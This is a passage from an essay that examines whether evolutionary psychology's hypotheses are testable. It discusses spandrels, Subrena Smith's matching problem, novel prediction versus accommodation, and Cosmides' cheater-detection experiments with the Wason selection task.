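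A researcher who reasoned only from men's adaptive problems would never predict that men have nipples. Forward inference cannot discover such by-products, so even a complete list of adaptive problems would not yield a complete list of what the mind contains. This limitation does not make the predictions from forward inference any less likely to be true.

### Replies to Gould and Lewontin

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked the cathedral example. Builders can support a dome above arches in several ways, and he argued that those of San Marco chose smooth triangular surfaces because these were good places for mosaics. If so, the shape does have a purpose. Dennett also argued that biologists have to ask what a trait is for, even to discover that it is for nothing. He seems to be right on both points. But Gould and Lewontin's point doesn't depend on the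 cathedral, because male nipples illustrate it too.

Buss and colleagues (1998) reply that alternative explanations need evidence too. They argue that anyone who calls a trait a by-product should identify the adaptation it accompanies, and anyone who thinks a trait acquired a new use should identify the old function, the new one and what caused the change. Without this evidence, calling a trait a "spandrel" is also telling a just-so story. The demand is fair when someone claims to know where a trait came from. Someone who only finds the evidence for an adaptation too weak doesn't have to meet it, because they can leave the trait's origin open.

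In 1996 the philosopher Harmon Holcomb defended evolutionary psychology as inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that accounts for the evidence better than its rivals. Geologists reason this way about events nobody saw. Holcomb argued that comparisons between species, together with controlled experiments, can justify accepting an evolutionary hypothesis as true. He called Steven Gangestad and Randy Thornhill's research on preferences for symmetrical bodies a model of success.

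Gangestad and Thornhill later helped develop the hypothesis that women's mate preferences shift around ovulation, which Costello and colleagues now count as refuted. This does not discredit Holcomb's method, but the best available explanation can still be false. How much confidence it deserves depends on how hard researchers have looked for alternatives.

Costello and colleagues note that Gould and Lewontin's 1979 critique came before modern evolutionary psychology and its experiments, but they answer it mainly by pointing to hypotheses that have failed. One example is the idea that male homosexuality evolved because gay men, who have fewer children themselves, help their relatives to have more. Under Hamilton's rule, a man's help would have to let his siblings raise two extra children for each child he gave up, just for him to break even genetically.

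Such failures refute the claim that no hypothesis in the field can fail, but answering the complaint that researchers replace each failed adaptive story with another would require looking at what they did next. Costello and colleagues also worry that academics widely regard the field as unfalsifiable. They cite a survey in which 111 academics rated their agreement with this criticism at 2.89 out of 5 on average, slightly below the midpoint.

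### Subrena Smith's matching problem

The philosopher Subrena Smith makes a more radical objection in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019). She accepts that the human mind evolved, but denies that evolutionary psychologists have the means to show which of its present mechanisms are ancient adaptations. She gives a shorter version of the argument in ProSocial World's *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn’t Possible* (2020). It runs roughly as follows:

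1. Evolutionary psychologists explain present behaviour by mechanisms that selection produced in our ancestors and that still perform the same function.
2. To support such an explanation, they must match a particular present mechanism to a particular ancestral one. They must show that both have the same function, and that the present one has it because it descends from the ancestral one.
3. Similarity is not enough, because similar experiences could produce similar mechanisms in each generation without any inherited design for them.
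4. Researchers cannot observe ancestral minds, and cannot reliably infer what they contained from the problems that ancestors faced.
5. Biologists' usual methods do not fill the gap. Thoughts leave no clear fossils, many experiments on people would be unethical or impossible, and other living species differ too much from humans.
6. Evolutionary psychologists therefore cannot support their explanations.

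In her view, matching behaviour instead of mechanisms does not help, because two people may do the same thing for different psychological reasons. If researchers classify behaviour by its evolved function, they assume what they need to prove. Classifying it by the mechanism that causes it would be circular, because they identify mechanisms by the behaviour those mechanisms produce.

Maung (2024), in *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry*, contrasts the evidence about mental mechanisms with the evidence about the heart. Fossils show that ancient vertebrates had hearts like those of living ones. Many groups descended from those animals have hearts that contract, and models indicate which kinds of contraction pump blood efficiently. For the mind, by contrast, casts of ancient skulls show only the outer surface of the brain.

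Maung applies the argument to depression, which researchers have explained in three incompatible ways. It may be a failure of an evolved mechanism for regulating sadness. It may be a response that once stopped people from abandoning a project too soon, but now does more harm than good. Or it may still help people concentrate on a difficult problem. Maung doubts that anyone can get enough evidence about ancestral minds to choose between them. All three are backward inferences from a known condition, and they show how easily researchers can produce such explanations.

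The fourth step challenges forward inference directly. Subrena Smith says that inferring a mechanism from an adaptive problem works only if all mental structures are adaptations. That requirement seems too strong. A researcher who predicts a mechanism for avoiding predators has to assume that selection solved that problem, but the mind can also contain any number of by-products. Her other reason, the grain problem, is harder to dismiss.

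Her argument also exposes a gap in the second premise. Even if selection produced a mechanism in our ancestors, a prediction about living people requires that they have kept it. Cave fish descend from fish that could see, but many are blind. Humans have had much less time to lose a mechanism, and most mental abilities remain useful, so loss may be unlikely, but a researcher still has to assume it did not happen.

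### Replies to the matching problem

The anthropologist Edward Hagen, replying on ProSocial World, points out that Subrena Smith herself accepts one such explanation. She considers it highly plausible that blinking when something touches the eye evolved to protect it, partly because other mammals and birds do it too. If many related species share a trait through common descent, their common ancestor probably had it, and so did the human ancestors in between, which researchers can infer without fossil evidence of the trait. Hagen argues that they can use the same kind of evidence for spatial memory, avoidance of infection and the attachment between mothers and infants.

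This is a good answer to the claim that matching is impossible, but it does not help with traits that only humans have. Hagen concedes that these are harder, and gives language as an example. Mutations in a gene called FOXP2 disrupt language, and DNA that regulates the gene changed unusually fast in the human lineage. But selection may have acted on one of the gene's other effects, and Hagen calls such evidence suggestive at best.

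Hagen also discusses reading, one of Subrena Smith's examples of an ability that selection did not design. Evolutionary psychologists can rule out reading as an adaptation because some people and whole societies do not read. Hagen admits that if everyone read, and no one remembered that people ever did not, evolutionary psychologists might wrongly conclude that reading was an adaptation. The value of cross-cultural evidence therefore depends on the range of societies that researchers can still study.

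For human-only traits, Hagen relies on inference to the best explanation. Scientists do not need direct evidence for every consequence of a hypothesis, and Subrena Smith accepts the explanation of blinking without direct evidence of the genes for it. The biologist Jerry Coyne makes a similar argument in *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020), published on Why Evolution Is True. He argues that Smith's standards would rule out much ordinary evolutionary biology, such as family trees of species for which nobody has found fossils of every ancestor.

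Coyne thinks that much of evolutionary psychology is untestable storytelling based on small samples, but he believes that researchers can strengthen or weaken particular hypotheses. For example, he passes on a suggestion to look for the sex difference in jealousy in societies where people do not connect sex with reproduction. Finding it there would count against the rival view that men simply reason about paternity, although custom could still explain the difference.

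Subrena Smith denies that she holds evolutionary psychology to a higher standard than biology. The example of the heart partly supports her, since biologists have much better evidence about the heart than evolutionary psychologists have about mental mechanisms. But evolutionary psychologists still have some evidence. A mechanism that humans share with many other mammals can meet most of her conditions. If only humans have the mechanism, the case for it must rest mainly on its design and on successful predictions that rival hypotheses do not make.

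The most recent exchange concerns usefulness more than testability. David Geary and David Moore commented on Costello and colleagues' defence of the field in *American Psychologist* in 2026, and Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues replied in *Beyond falsifiability* (2026). Moore considers evolutionary explanations unnecessary for explaining how traits develop. Costello and colleagues answer that evolutionary theory is valuable for generating hypotheses and that knowing what a trait is for has practical use. Moore's objection is strongest where psychologists already know the mechanism and can trace its development in children. A researcher making a forward inference does not yet know the mechanism, so cannot trace its development.

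## What makes a prediction novel

Evolutionary psychologists often answer the charge of telling just-so stories by pointing to successful predictions, but some of these are much stronger evidence than others. Anyone could have predicted that parents care more about their own children than about strangers' children, whatever they thought about evolution. A successful prediction supports an evolutionary explanation only if rival hypotheses do not predict the same features, which is the fourth premise.

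### Three senses of "novel"

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), philosophers have meant several things by a novel prediction. Three of them matter most for evolutionary psychology:

- **Temporal novelty:** nobody had observed the result when researchers proposed the hypothesis.
- **Use-novelty:** the researchers did not use the result to build the hypothesis, even if they knew about it.
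- **Novelty against rivals:** the best competing hypothesis gives no reason to expect the result.

A prediction can be novel in one sense and not in another. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts a little more with each orbit than Isaac Newton's theory implies. Astronomers had known this for decades when Albert Einstein explained it in 1915 with his general theory of relativity, so the result was not temporally novel. But the philosopher Elie Zahar considered it novel because, he argued, Einstein had not used the shift to build his theory. Alan Musgrave counted it as novel because Newton's theory did not predict it.

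Early discussions usually relied on temporal novelty, as Dellsén (2025) notes in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*. Many philosophers turned to use-novelty because it seemed odd that support for a theory should depend on when someone made an observation. But use-novelty depends on what a researcher was thinking, which is hard to check. This is a bigger problem in psychology than in astronomy, because a psychologist has spent a lifetime watching people fall in love, quarrel and favour their relatives, and may build this knowledge into a hypothesis without noticing. Alexander's description of a eusocial mammal is a clearer case, because nobody yet knew how naked mole-rat colonies worked.

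### What the rival predicts

Suppose a result has a 90% chance of occurring if a hypothesis is true and an 80% chance if its rival is true. Observing the result then favours the hypothesis by a ratio of only

0.9 / 0.8 ≈ 1.1

If the hypothesis and its rival seemed equally likely beforehand, the result raises the hypothesis's probability from 50% to about 53%. If the result instead had a 10% chance under the rival, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the probability would rise to 90%. Matching the support from one such result would take 19 independent results of the weaker kind.

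A failure would also be stronger evidence in the stronger test, favouring the rival by 9 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 in the weaker test. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis is unlikely to pass it.

A prediction that specifies only a direction can rarely be a very severe test. If a rival hypothesis doesn't predict whether men or women will score higher, and each outcome seems equally likely under it, a correct prediction can favour the hypothesis being tested by at most 2 to 1. Hamilton's model of wasps allowed a more severe test because it predicted numbers. Suppose a rival implied only that the share of sons lies between 0 and 50%, with every value equally likely. The chance of a result within two percentage points of 25% would then be 4/50, or 8%. If Hamilton's model gave such a result an 80% chance, observing it would favour his model by 10 to 1.

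Evidence that two rival hypotheses both predict does little to decide between them. In 1983 Randy and Nancy Thornhill proposed that men have an evolved mechanism that makes them readier to commit rape when they cannot attract partners. One piece of evidence was that convicted rapists tended to be of low social status. But Costello and colleagues point out that women may be more reluctant to report powerful men, who can retaliate or escape punishment. Poor men would then be over-represented in prison even if rich men committed rape just as often.

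Later evidence went against the hypothesis. Estimates of the share of men who express some willingness to commit rape range from 19% to 35%. In a survey of incels, an online subculture of men who define themselves by their failure to find partners, the share was 13.6%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different surveys and men may lie about such a question, but the difference is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Costello and colleagues also cite a study in which male celebrities, who seldom lack potential partners, were far more likely than other men to commit sexual offences. They conclude that the hypothesis, at least in its original form, is almost certainly false.

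### Prediction and accommodation

Accommodation means fitting a hypothesis to results already known. In the 19th century, William Whewell argued that when a theory correctly predicts a surprising result, the success cannot be due to chance and the theory must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". Mill had a point, because a hypothesis has the same implications whether people thought of it before or after they saw the data.

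Accommodated evidence can even be conclusive. In an example from Mayo, someone calculates the average test score of a class from the students' scores. The scores are conclusive evidence for that average, even though the person used them to calculate it.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a faulty method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Most data contain random errors. A sufficiently flexible hypothesis can fit the errors as well as the real pattern, and will then do badly on new data, where the errors are different. Statisticians can guard against this by penalising flexibility. One common method scores a model by

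log L − k

where L is the probability of the data according to the best-fitting version of the model, and k is the number of values that researchers can adjust to improve the fit. Suppose a straight line has two adjustable values and a log L of −20, while a wavy curve has six and a log L of −18. The curve fits the data better, but its score is −24 and the line's is −22, so the line should predict new data more accurately.

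Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all of it. If other scientists can inspect both theories and calculate their scores, it makes no difference that Penny predicted some of the data. If they cannot, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit.

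Evolutionary psychologists are usually in the second situation. They state most of their hypotheses in words. Costello and colleagues warn that researchers can interpret the same words differently, and recommend more mathematical and computer models. A verbal hypothesis may also have many adjustable values, such as which sex shows an effect, in which kind of relationship and in response to which cue, but nobody can count them. Whether researchers proposed the hypothesis before or after seeing the results is therefore an important clue to whether they fitted it to chance patterns in the data.

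The philosopher John Worrall argues that accommodated data can support the part of a theory they were used to work out, but not the theory's central claim. For example, light from a sodium lamp forms bright and dark bands when it passes through two slits. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists calculate it from the bands. The bands support that wavelength only if there is other evidence that light is a wave. Once physicists know the wavelength, they can predict the result of an experiment with one slit, and a successful prediction supports the wave theory itself.

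Similarly, Hamilton's rule does not specify which cues people use to recognise kin. If researchers try ten cues and find that one works, they learn something about people, but they have not tested the claim that kin selection produced the mechanism. To test that claim, they need to check another of its consequences, one they did not use to choose the cue.

### When a method earns trust

Successful predictions can also support the method that produced them. Patrick Maher, another philosopher, compares two people who each list the results of 100 coin tosses. One has seen the first 99 tosses and guesses the last. The other predicts all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person about the final toss, because anyone is very unlikely to guess 99 tosses correctly by luck.

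Suppose one person in 1,000 has an infallible way of predicting coin tosses and everyone else guesses. There is about a 51% chance that someone who correctly predicts ten tosses has the infallible method, since a guesser gets all ten right only once in 1,024 attempts on average. After 20 correct predictions, the chance is 99.9%.

If forward inference often produced surprising and correct predictions, researchers would have reason to trust the next one before testing it. This would partly answer Matsumoto's concern that a hypothesis from an unreliable source needs stronger evidence. But researchers would have to count the failures too. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin tosses, on average one will get all ten right, and anyone who hears only about that person will be badly misled about their ability to predict tosses.

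Even a real record of success does not guarantee that a theory is true. Ptolemy's astronomy placed the Earth at the centre of the universe, yet some philosophers credit it with novel predictions that succeeded. Accommodation also has an advantage over prediction, since researchers who have announced a prediction may be tempted to manipulate the data to confirm it. Dellsén argues that data collected before the hypothesis existed are less likely to be corrupted in this way.

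### Lakatos's criterion

Costello and colleagues defend revisions using Lakatos's idea of a "protective belt". Lakatos judged a series of theories over time, which he called a research programme. He called the principles that its supporters never revise its hard core. A programme is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some new and unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if those predictions are correct. A programme that only adjusts its assumptions to fit each result that conflicts with it is pseudoscientific by this standard.

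In *Are evolutionary explanations unfalsifiable?*, Ketelaar and Ellis (2000) apply this criterion to evolutionary psychology, using explanations of family violence, sexual jealousy and fathers' investment in children. They trace the charge that the field is unfalsifiable to a mistaken view of science associated with Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must risk refutation by observation. They consider evolutionary psychology progressive because it can account for apparent anomalies and generate novel predictions. They do not regard competition between evolutionary hypotheses as a weakness, because it results from the field's several levels of explanation. For example, two hypotheses about jealousy can conflict even though both are compatible with natural selection.

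One objection is that the hard core is natural selection, which biologists accept on evidence mostly from outside psychology. No discovery about jealousy will overturn it, and a successful prediction about jealousy adds little support for it. The interesting question is whether the middle-level theories and specific hypotheses are progressive, and some may be while others are not.

The ability to absorb anomalies is also a doubtful virtue, since Gould and Lewontin complained about exactly that. An example is the hypothesis that homosexuality evolved because gay men help their relatives. Some studies of Samoan *fa'afafine*, who are biologically male and attracted to men and often live as women, have found that they are more willing to invest in nieces and nephews. Studies of gay men in several countries, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, have not found this, and an American study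 found that gay men gave less money to their siblings than heterosexual men did.

Costello and colleagues mention, but do not adopt, the excuse that family rejection may suppress gay men's generosity. To meet Lakatos's criterion, a defender would have to derive a new prediction from this, such as that gay men whose families accept them give more than their heterosexual brothers do. The revision would be progressive if researchers tested and confirmed this prediction. Without such a test, the revision only protects the hypothesis.

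Lakatos's criterion also has no deadline. According to Rubin's *The Replication Crisis in Lakatos' Philosophy of Science* (2025), researchers who follow Lakatos can temporarily ignore a failed replication or treat it as a reason to develop the theory. This is sensible for a young theory, but it lets supporters of a weak one wait indefinitely. The criterion is also comparative, because a programme defeats a rival by being more empirically progressive over the long run. To meet it, evolutionary psychologists need a better record of novel predictions than psychologists who explain the same behaviour by learning or social roles.

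### Successes that evolutionary psychologists claim

Lewis and colleagues believe that middle-level theories lead researchers to hypotheses they would be unlikely to think of otherwise. Costello and colleagues list hypotheses that they consider strongly supported and that tests could have refuted. The listed hypotheses vary a good deal in novelty.

The best example of a novel prediction may be Silverman and Eals's prediction that women would remember the locations of objects better than men. Costello and colleagues say that researchers had previously overlooked this ability and that later studies confirmed the difference, so the prediction probably has both temporal novelty and use-novelty. Its novelty against rivals is less clear. The spatial tests on which men did better measured other abilities, such as mentally rotating an object, so they did not provide a rival theory of memory for locations.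 Someone who thought that girls get more practice at keeping track of household objects could have made the same prediction, but no one with that view seems to have done so first. This counts in favour of forward inference as a method of discovery.

Another item on the list is the descent illusion, in which people judge a vertical drop to be greater from the top than from the bottom. The evolutionary explanation is that climbing down is more dangerous than climbing up, so ancestors who overestimated a drop from above would have been less likely to attempt it. Few people notice this illusion in daily life, so a researcher is less likely to have unconsciously built the hypothesis around it than around a familiar fact about love or jealousy. An explanation based only on how the eye and brain judge distance would still compete with the evolutionary one.

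The hypothesis that disgust evolved to prevent disease leads to more familiar predictions. Costello and colleagues suggest testing whether people who are easily disgusted get fewer infections. If they don't, that would count against the hypothesis. But people who avoid filth should get fewer infections whether they inherited their disgust or learned it from their parents, so a positive result would barely favour the evolutionary explanation over a cultural one.

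Trivers's theory of parental investment has passed a more severe test in species whose males invest more in the young than females do. Males are the choosier sex in Mormon crickets, in birds called red phalaropes, and in some pipefish and seahorses. The theory that females are choosier by nature predicts the reverse. The observations therefore distinguish between the two theories, even if biologists already knew these facts when Trivers wrote.

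### Mate preferences in 37 cultures

Buss used the same theory to predict that women would care more than men about whether a potential partner can provide resources. Women have to invest more than men to produce a child, since only women become pregnant and breastfeed, and a partner's help would have made a large difference to ancestral mothers. Costello and colleagues cite Buss's 1989 survey of mate preferences in 37 cultures, along with a large 2020 replication by Walter and colleagues, as evidence that women worldwide prefer husbands who are able and willing to provide for them and their children.

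The survey's findings were only partly novel in the temporal sense. People commonly believed long before 1989 that women care about a husband's income, but few could have been confident that women would care more than men about a spouse's income across such varied cultures.

It is also unclear whether the prediction was use-novel. Trivers developed his 1972 theory without Buss's data and with many kinds of animals in mind, so he did not build it to fit the survey. But the theory left Buss some choice over what to predict. Human fathers often invest heavily in their children too, so another researcher might have emphasised how choosy men should be. Familiarity with the stereotype may have helped Buss choose the prediction that succeeded.

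The prediction is weakest on novelty against rivals. If women prefer richer men because social roles give women fewer ways to earn money, the same difference should appear in most societies, since men control most of the wealth in most of them. An average difference across many cultures is therefore closer to the case where the ratio is 1.1 than to the case where it is 9. Researchers could learn more by comparing societies where women's opportunities differ, if each side stated in advance how much the preference should change.

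The 2020 replication does not solve this problem. Repeating a survey can show that the first result was not an accident of one sample or decade, which strengthens the fifth premise. But a rival hypothesis that predicted the first result usually predicts the second as well, so even many successful replications might not strengthen the fourth premise.

Costello and colleagues also cite evidence that the preference influences whom people marry, but results on divorce are less consistent. Women should be more likely to leave husbands who fail to provide, and in many places they are. Costello and colleagues attribute the exceptions to laws that prevent women from divorcing and to women's reasons for staying, such as fear of violence. These explanations are reasonable, but they came after the results. Researchers could turn them into novel predictions by using them to forecast how divorce would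 change after a country altered its law.

### From examples to a success rate

A list of successes does not show how often the method succeeds. Costello and colleagues say that their list of refuted hypotheses is incomplete and that they chose the ones they found most convincingly refuted, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate either.

The danger of selecting successes afterwards is well known in statistics. A study that Mayo discusses compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. It found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons some were likely to appear by chance. A researcher who compares 20 experiences with 10 traits makes 200 comparisons. If none of the experiences has any effect and each comparison still has a 5% chance of appearing significant, about ten will, and the researcher could then invent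 an explanation for each.

Preregistration protects against this by having researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect any data. Readers can then see what the researchers predicted and how many comparisons they intended to make. This makes use-novelty much easier to check, although what the researchers already knew about people can still influence their prediction. Preregistration also doesn't rule out a rival hypothesis that makes the same prediction.

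Replication rates give some idea of how reliable published psychology results are. Rubin cites a 2015 project that tried to replicate 100 psychology studies and rated 39% of the effects as successfully replicated. This figure covers psychology in general, and evolutionary psychology may do better or worse. To judge forward inference by its record, researchers would need a representative sample of the field's hypotheses. They would then need to find out how many came before their data, how many contradicted rival predictions, and how many of those succeeded when other researchers repeated the tests.

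## Cheater detection and the Wason selection task

Evolutionary psychologists often present cheater detection as their greatest success in explaining human reasoning. In *The logic of social exchange*, Cosmides (1989) started from the conditions under which cooperation can evolve and predicted that people would be unusually good at spotting cheaters. She tested this with the Wason selection task, a four-card puzzle that psychologists had used since the 1960s to study logical reasoning.

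### The four cards

Peter Wason introduced the selection task in 1966. *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?* (Sperber and Girotto, 2002) gives a version with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show A, B, 2 and 5. The rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. The task is to decide which cards one needs to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

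The answer is A and 5. An A with a number other than 2 on the back would break the rule, and so would a 5 with an A on the back. The 2 cannot break it, because the rule allows other letters to go with a 2. Most people choose only the A, or the A and the 2, and more than 80% get the puzzle wrong.

In another version, the reader is a police officer in a bar. Each card shows what a person is drinking on one side and that person's age on the other. The rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. More than half of people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same. Both rules have the form "if P, then Q", and only a card that combines P with not-Q breaks them:

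| Logical category | Letters and numbers | Drinking age | Turn over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | Beer | Yes |
| not-P | B | Coke | No |
| Q | 2 | 24 years old | No |
| not-Q | 5 | 16 years old | Yes |

Familiar subject matter is not enough to make the task easy. Cosmides and Tooby (2015), in *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange*, put the usual success rate at 5% to 30% for rules that describe facts, and 65% to 80% for rules about exchange. Only 26% of 111 students solved a problem about whether a disease makes people forgetful, but 76% solved one about teenagers who have to fill the tank if they borrow their parents' car. Students who have just taken a one-semester course in logic do no better than others.

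### Why exchange requires people to notice cheats

Suppose two people meet ten times, and each time either can do the other a favour that lowers the giver's fitness by 1 unit and raises the receiver's by 3. If both always help, each gains 2 per meeting, or 20 in all. If one always helps and the other always cheats, the helper loses 10 and the cheat gains 30. If both always cheat, neither gains anything. When half the population always helps, half always cheats and partners meet at random, helpers average 5 and cheats average 15, so cheating spreads.

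Now suppose helpers stop helping anyone who does not return the first favour. They still gain 20 with each other but lose only 1 to a cheat, who gains 3. Helpers now average 9.5 and cheats 1.5.

Exchange between unrelated people can therefore evolve only if helpers notice cheats and treat them differently. Cosmides and Tooby built social contract theory on this result. They define a social contract as a rule that anyone who takes a certain benefit must meet a certain requirement. A cheat takes the benefit without meeting the requirement, so a mind designed to find cheats should check people who have taken the benefit and people who have not met the requirement. In the bar, these are the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

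The mathematics supports only a weaker conclusion. A helper who stops helping after an unreturned favour would do well in the example without searching for hidden cheats among strangers. Sperber and Girotto mention vampire bats, which seem to detect a cheat by noticing that a bat with a full stomach is not sharing its blood. Human bargains take so many forms that people need a more abstract idea of cheating, but a more general mental ability might provide it. So the third premise, that any solution needs certain design features, is secure if the feature is noticing unreturned favours, but not if it is a specialised procedure for finding cheats.

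### Cassava root and tattoos

When Cosmides began her experiments, most psychologists explained success on the task by familiarity. On this view, people may solve the drinking problem because they remember someone who drank under age. To test this, Cosmides invented rules that nobody could have met before, such as "If a man eats cassava root, then he must have a tattoo on ..." In one story, cassava root was a prized aphrodisiac that men had to earn the right to eat, which made the rule a social contract. In another, tattooed men lived in a different place and perhaps ate whatever was most available there, so the same rule only described what men ate.

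She ran four experiments, each with 24 Harvard students who solved four problems. In the first experiment the social contract was a law, and in the second it was a private bargain. The percentages who chose P and not-Q were:

| Problem | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar social contract | 75% | 71% |
| Unfamiliar description | 21% | 25% |
| Arbitrary rule about letters and numbers | 25% | 29% |
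| Familiar description, about travel | 46% | 38% |

Familiarity may have helped people a little with the travel rule, but it cannot explain why they did best on a bargain they had never heard of. Stories about exchange might still have helped them think logically, and the result can't rule this out because people looking for cheats would choose the same two cards as people applying logic.

The third and fourth experiments separated the two by switching the rule around. The new rule was that if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root. In logic, only a tattooed man who does not eat cassava root breaks this rule, so the logical choice is the man with a tattoo and the man eating something else. Neither can be a cheat, because one has met the requirement and the other has not taken the benefit. To find cheats, people have to choose the cards that are logically wrong:

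| Card | Original rule | Switched rule | Could this man be a cheat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats cassava root | P | Q | Yes |
| Eats something else | not-P | not-Q | No |
| Has a tattoo | Q | P | No |
| Has no tattoo | not-Q | not-P | Yes |

In the third experiment, 67% of students chose not-P and Q, the two cards that could reveal a cheat, as did 75% in the fourth. Only one of the 48 students chose the logically correct pair. People very rarely choose not-P and Q on problems that are not switched social contracts, and only one person did so across all four experiments. The samples were small and all the students were at Harvard, but differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

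### How much of this was a prediction?

Psychologists already knew that people did well on the drinking-age rule. Cosmides counted 16 published experiments with rules that she classed as social contracts, and all of them showed a large effect. Of 19 experiments with other everyday rules, three showed a substantial effect, two a weak one and 14 none. Her theory explains this pattern well, but she classified the rules after the results were known, so the theory accommodated the results rather than predicting them.

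By contrast, nobody had tested a switched rule before, and the theories based on familiarity and logic gave no reason to expect people to choose the logically wrong cards. The prediction that they would was therefore novel in the stricter sense, at least relative to those theories.

Some later findings led to revisions. In 1992 Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug used rules such as one requiring employees who get a pension to have worked for the firm for over ten years. People asked to take the employer's side checked employees with pensions and those who had worked for less than ten years. Those asked to take the employee's side checked employees without pensions and those who had worked for longer. Both groups had the same rule, but each looked for cheating by the other side, even though this led those on the employee's side to a logically wrong choice.

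Cosmides and Tooby count this as a success, since one party's benefit in a bargain is the other's requirement. But the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd (1999), in *Evolutionary Psychology: The Burdens of Proof*, points out that Cosmides had originally tied good performance to whether people see a rule as a social contract. Gigerenzer and Hug found that, to do well, people also had to take the side of someone who could be cheated. Lloyd is right that this changed the prediction, though the change follows naturally from the idea of looking for cheats. Later adding a second mechanism, for precautions against danger, was a larger revision.

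### Permission schemas

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed a rival explanation in 1985. They argued that people learn from everyday experience how permission works, and store this knowledge as a "permission schema" made up of four rules:

1. If someone is to take the action, they must satisfy the precondition.
2. If they are not to take the action, they need not satisfy the precondition.
3. If they satisfy the precondition, they may take the action.
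4. If they do not satisfy the precondition, they must not take the action.

These rules explain success on the drinking problem without any mechanism for detecting cheats. Cheng and Holyoak also tested a rule with almost no content, that anyone who takes action A must first satisfy precondition P, and 61% of people solved it, compared with 19% for a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides objected that only the permission problem restated its rule in different words, and that people have long experience of preconditions but none of letters paired with numbers. These are reasonable criticisms of the comparison, but they do not show that the schema is wrong.

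The permission schema can also explain the switched rule. "If a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root" matches the schema's third rule, with the tattoo as the precondition. Someone who recognises this can apply the fourth rule to the man without a tattoo and the first to the man eating cassava root, and will then check exactly the two men who might be cheating. So although the switched-rule experiment is the strongest evidence against the logic and familiarity explanations, it doesn't rule out the permission schema.

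To decide between the two theories, researchers need permission rules that have nothing to do with cheating. In one pair of problems, the elders of a community require adolescents to tie a piece of red volcanic rock around the ankle before doing something. 80% of people answered correctly when the rule was about going out at night, which adolescents enjoy, but only 44% did when it was about taking out the garbage. A permission schema doesn't explain the difference, because both rules have the same form and come from the same authority.

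However, 44% is well above the 5% to 30% that Cosmides and Tooby give for descriptions. People seem to reason somewhat better about permission than about descriptions even when nobody benefits, and better still when somebody does. This suggests that neither permission nor cheater detection is the whole explanation.

### Benefit, intent and ability

Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, derived a more specific prediction from the function of detecting cheats. In their view, the function is to identify people who are likely to cheat again, so that one can avoid them. Someone who breaks a bargain by mistake does not reveal such a tendency, even though the other party loses just as much. People should therefore look for violations less when:

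- the violator would not benefit
- the violation would be an accident
- the situation makes cheating difficult.

They tested this by varying the story around a rule. When the potential violator had a reason to cheat on purpose, 68% of people answered correctly. When she was well-meaning but inattentive and would not benefit from a mistake, only 27% did. Further experiments varied intention and benefit separately. According to Cosmides and Tooby, removing either one lowered performance by about the same amount, and removing both lowered it by twice as much. Cosmides and colleagues report that people also failed to search for violations when the situation made cheating difficult.

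These results are better evidence for social contract theory than the original experiments were. If people reason with a permission schema, they should detect violations whether or not they are deliberate. An economic explanation, that people learn to spot losses so that they can recover them, makes the same prediction. For safety rules, by contrast, Laurence Fiddick found that people detected accidental and deliberate violations about equally well, as one would expect if the purpose is to notice danger.

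The idea that intentions matter also has a basis in models of cooperation. Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby (2010), in *Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading*, suggest that exchange is rare among animals because it is hard to tell who intends to cooperate. But someone who knew nothing about evolution could have expected people to distinguish accidents from cheating, since the distinction is common in law and parenting. The results rule out theories that ignore motives, but they are consistent with a general understanding of other people's motives combined with an ordinary wish to avoid being exploited.

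### The logic of duties

Jerry Fodor argued in 2000 that the comparison between bargains and descriptions was unfair. People given a rule that describes facts have to work out whether it is true, whereas people given a rule that imposes a duty take the rule for granted and ask who has broken it. Fodor thought that this difference alone made the second kind of problem easier, so researchers need not suppose that people have a mechanism for detecting cheats.

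This is a fair objection to Cosmides's first four experiments, which compared social contracts mainly with descriptions, but it does not explain the later results. The rule about taking out the garbage imposed a duty just as the rule about going out at night did. The honest-mistake and deliberate-cheating versions of the task also involved the same duty, yet their success rates differed by 41 percentage points.

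Ken Manktelow and David Over propose a more flexible account, in which people reason well about any duty when somebody stands to gain or lose. This explains why benefits matter and why people also reason well about precautions. Unlike social contract theory, it implies that one mental system handles both social contracts and precautions, so damage to it should impair reasoning about both.

### A patient who had trouble with bargains

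Valerie Stone and her colleagues tested this implication in 2002 with a man known as R.M. He had damage on both sides of the brain, in areas at the base of the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes. They gave him Wason tasks about social contracts and precautions that healthy people found equally difficult:

| | Social contracts | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 70% | 71% |
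| R.M. | 39% | 70% |

Among healthy people, an individual's two scores differed by 1.2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 11.5. R.M.'s scores differed by 31 points, more than 2.5 standard deviations from that average. He could still follow a conditional rule and pick out the right cards, so a general loss of reasoning ability does not explain his trouble with bargains.

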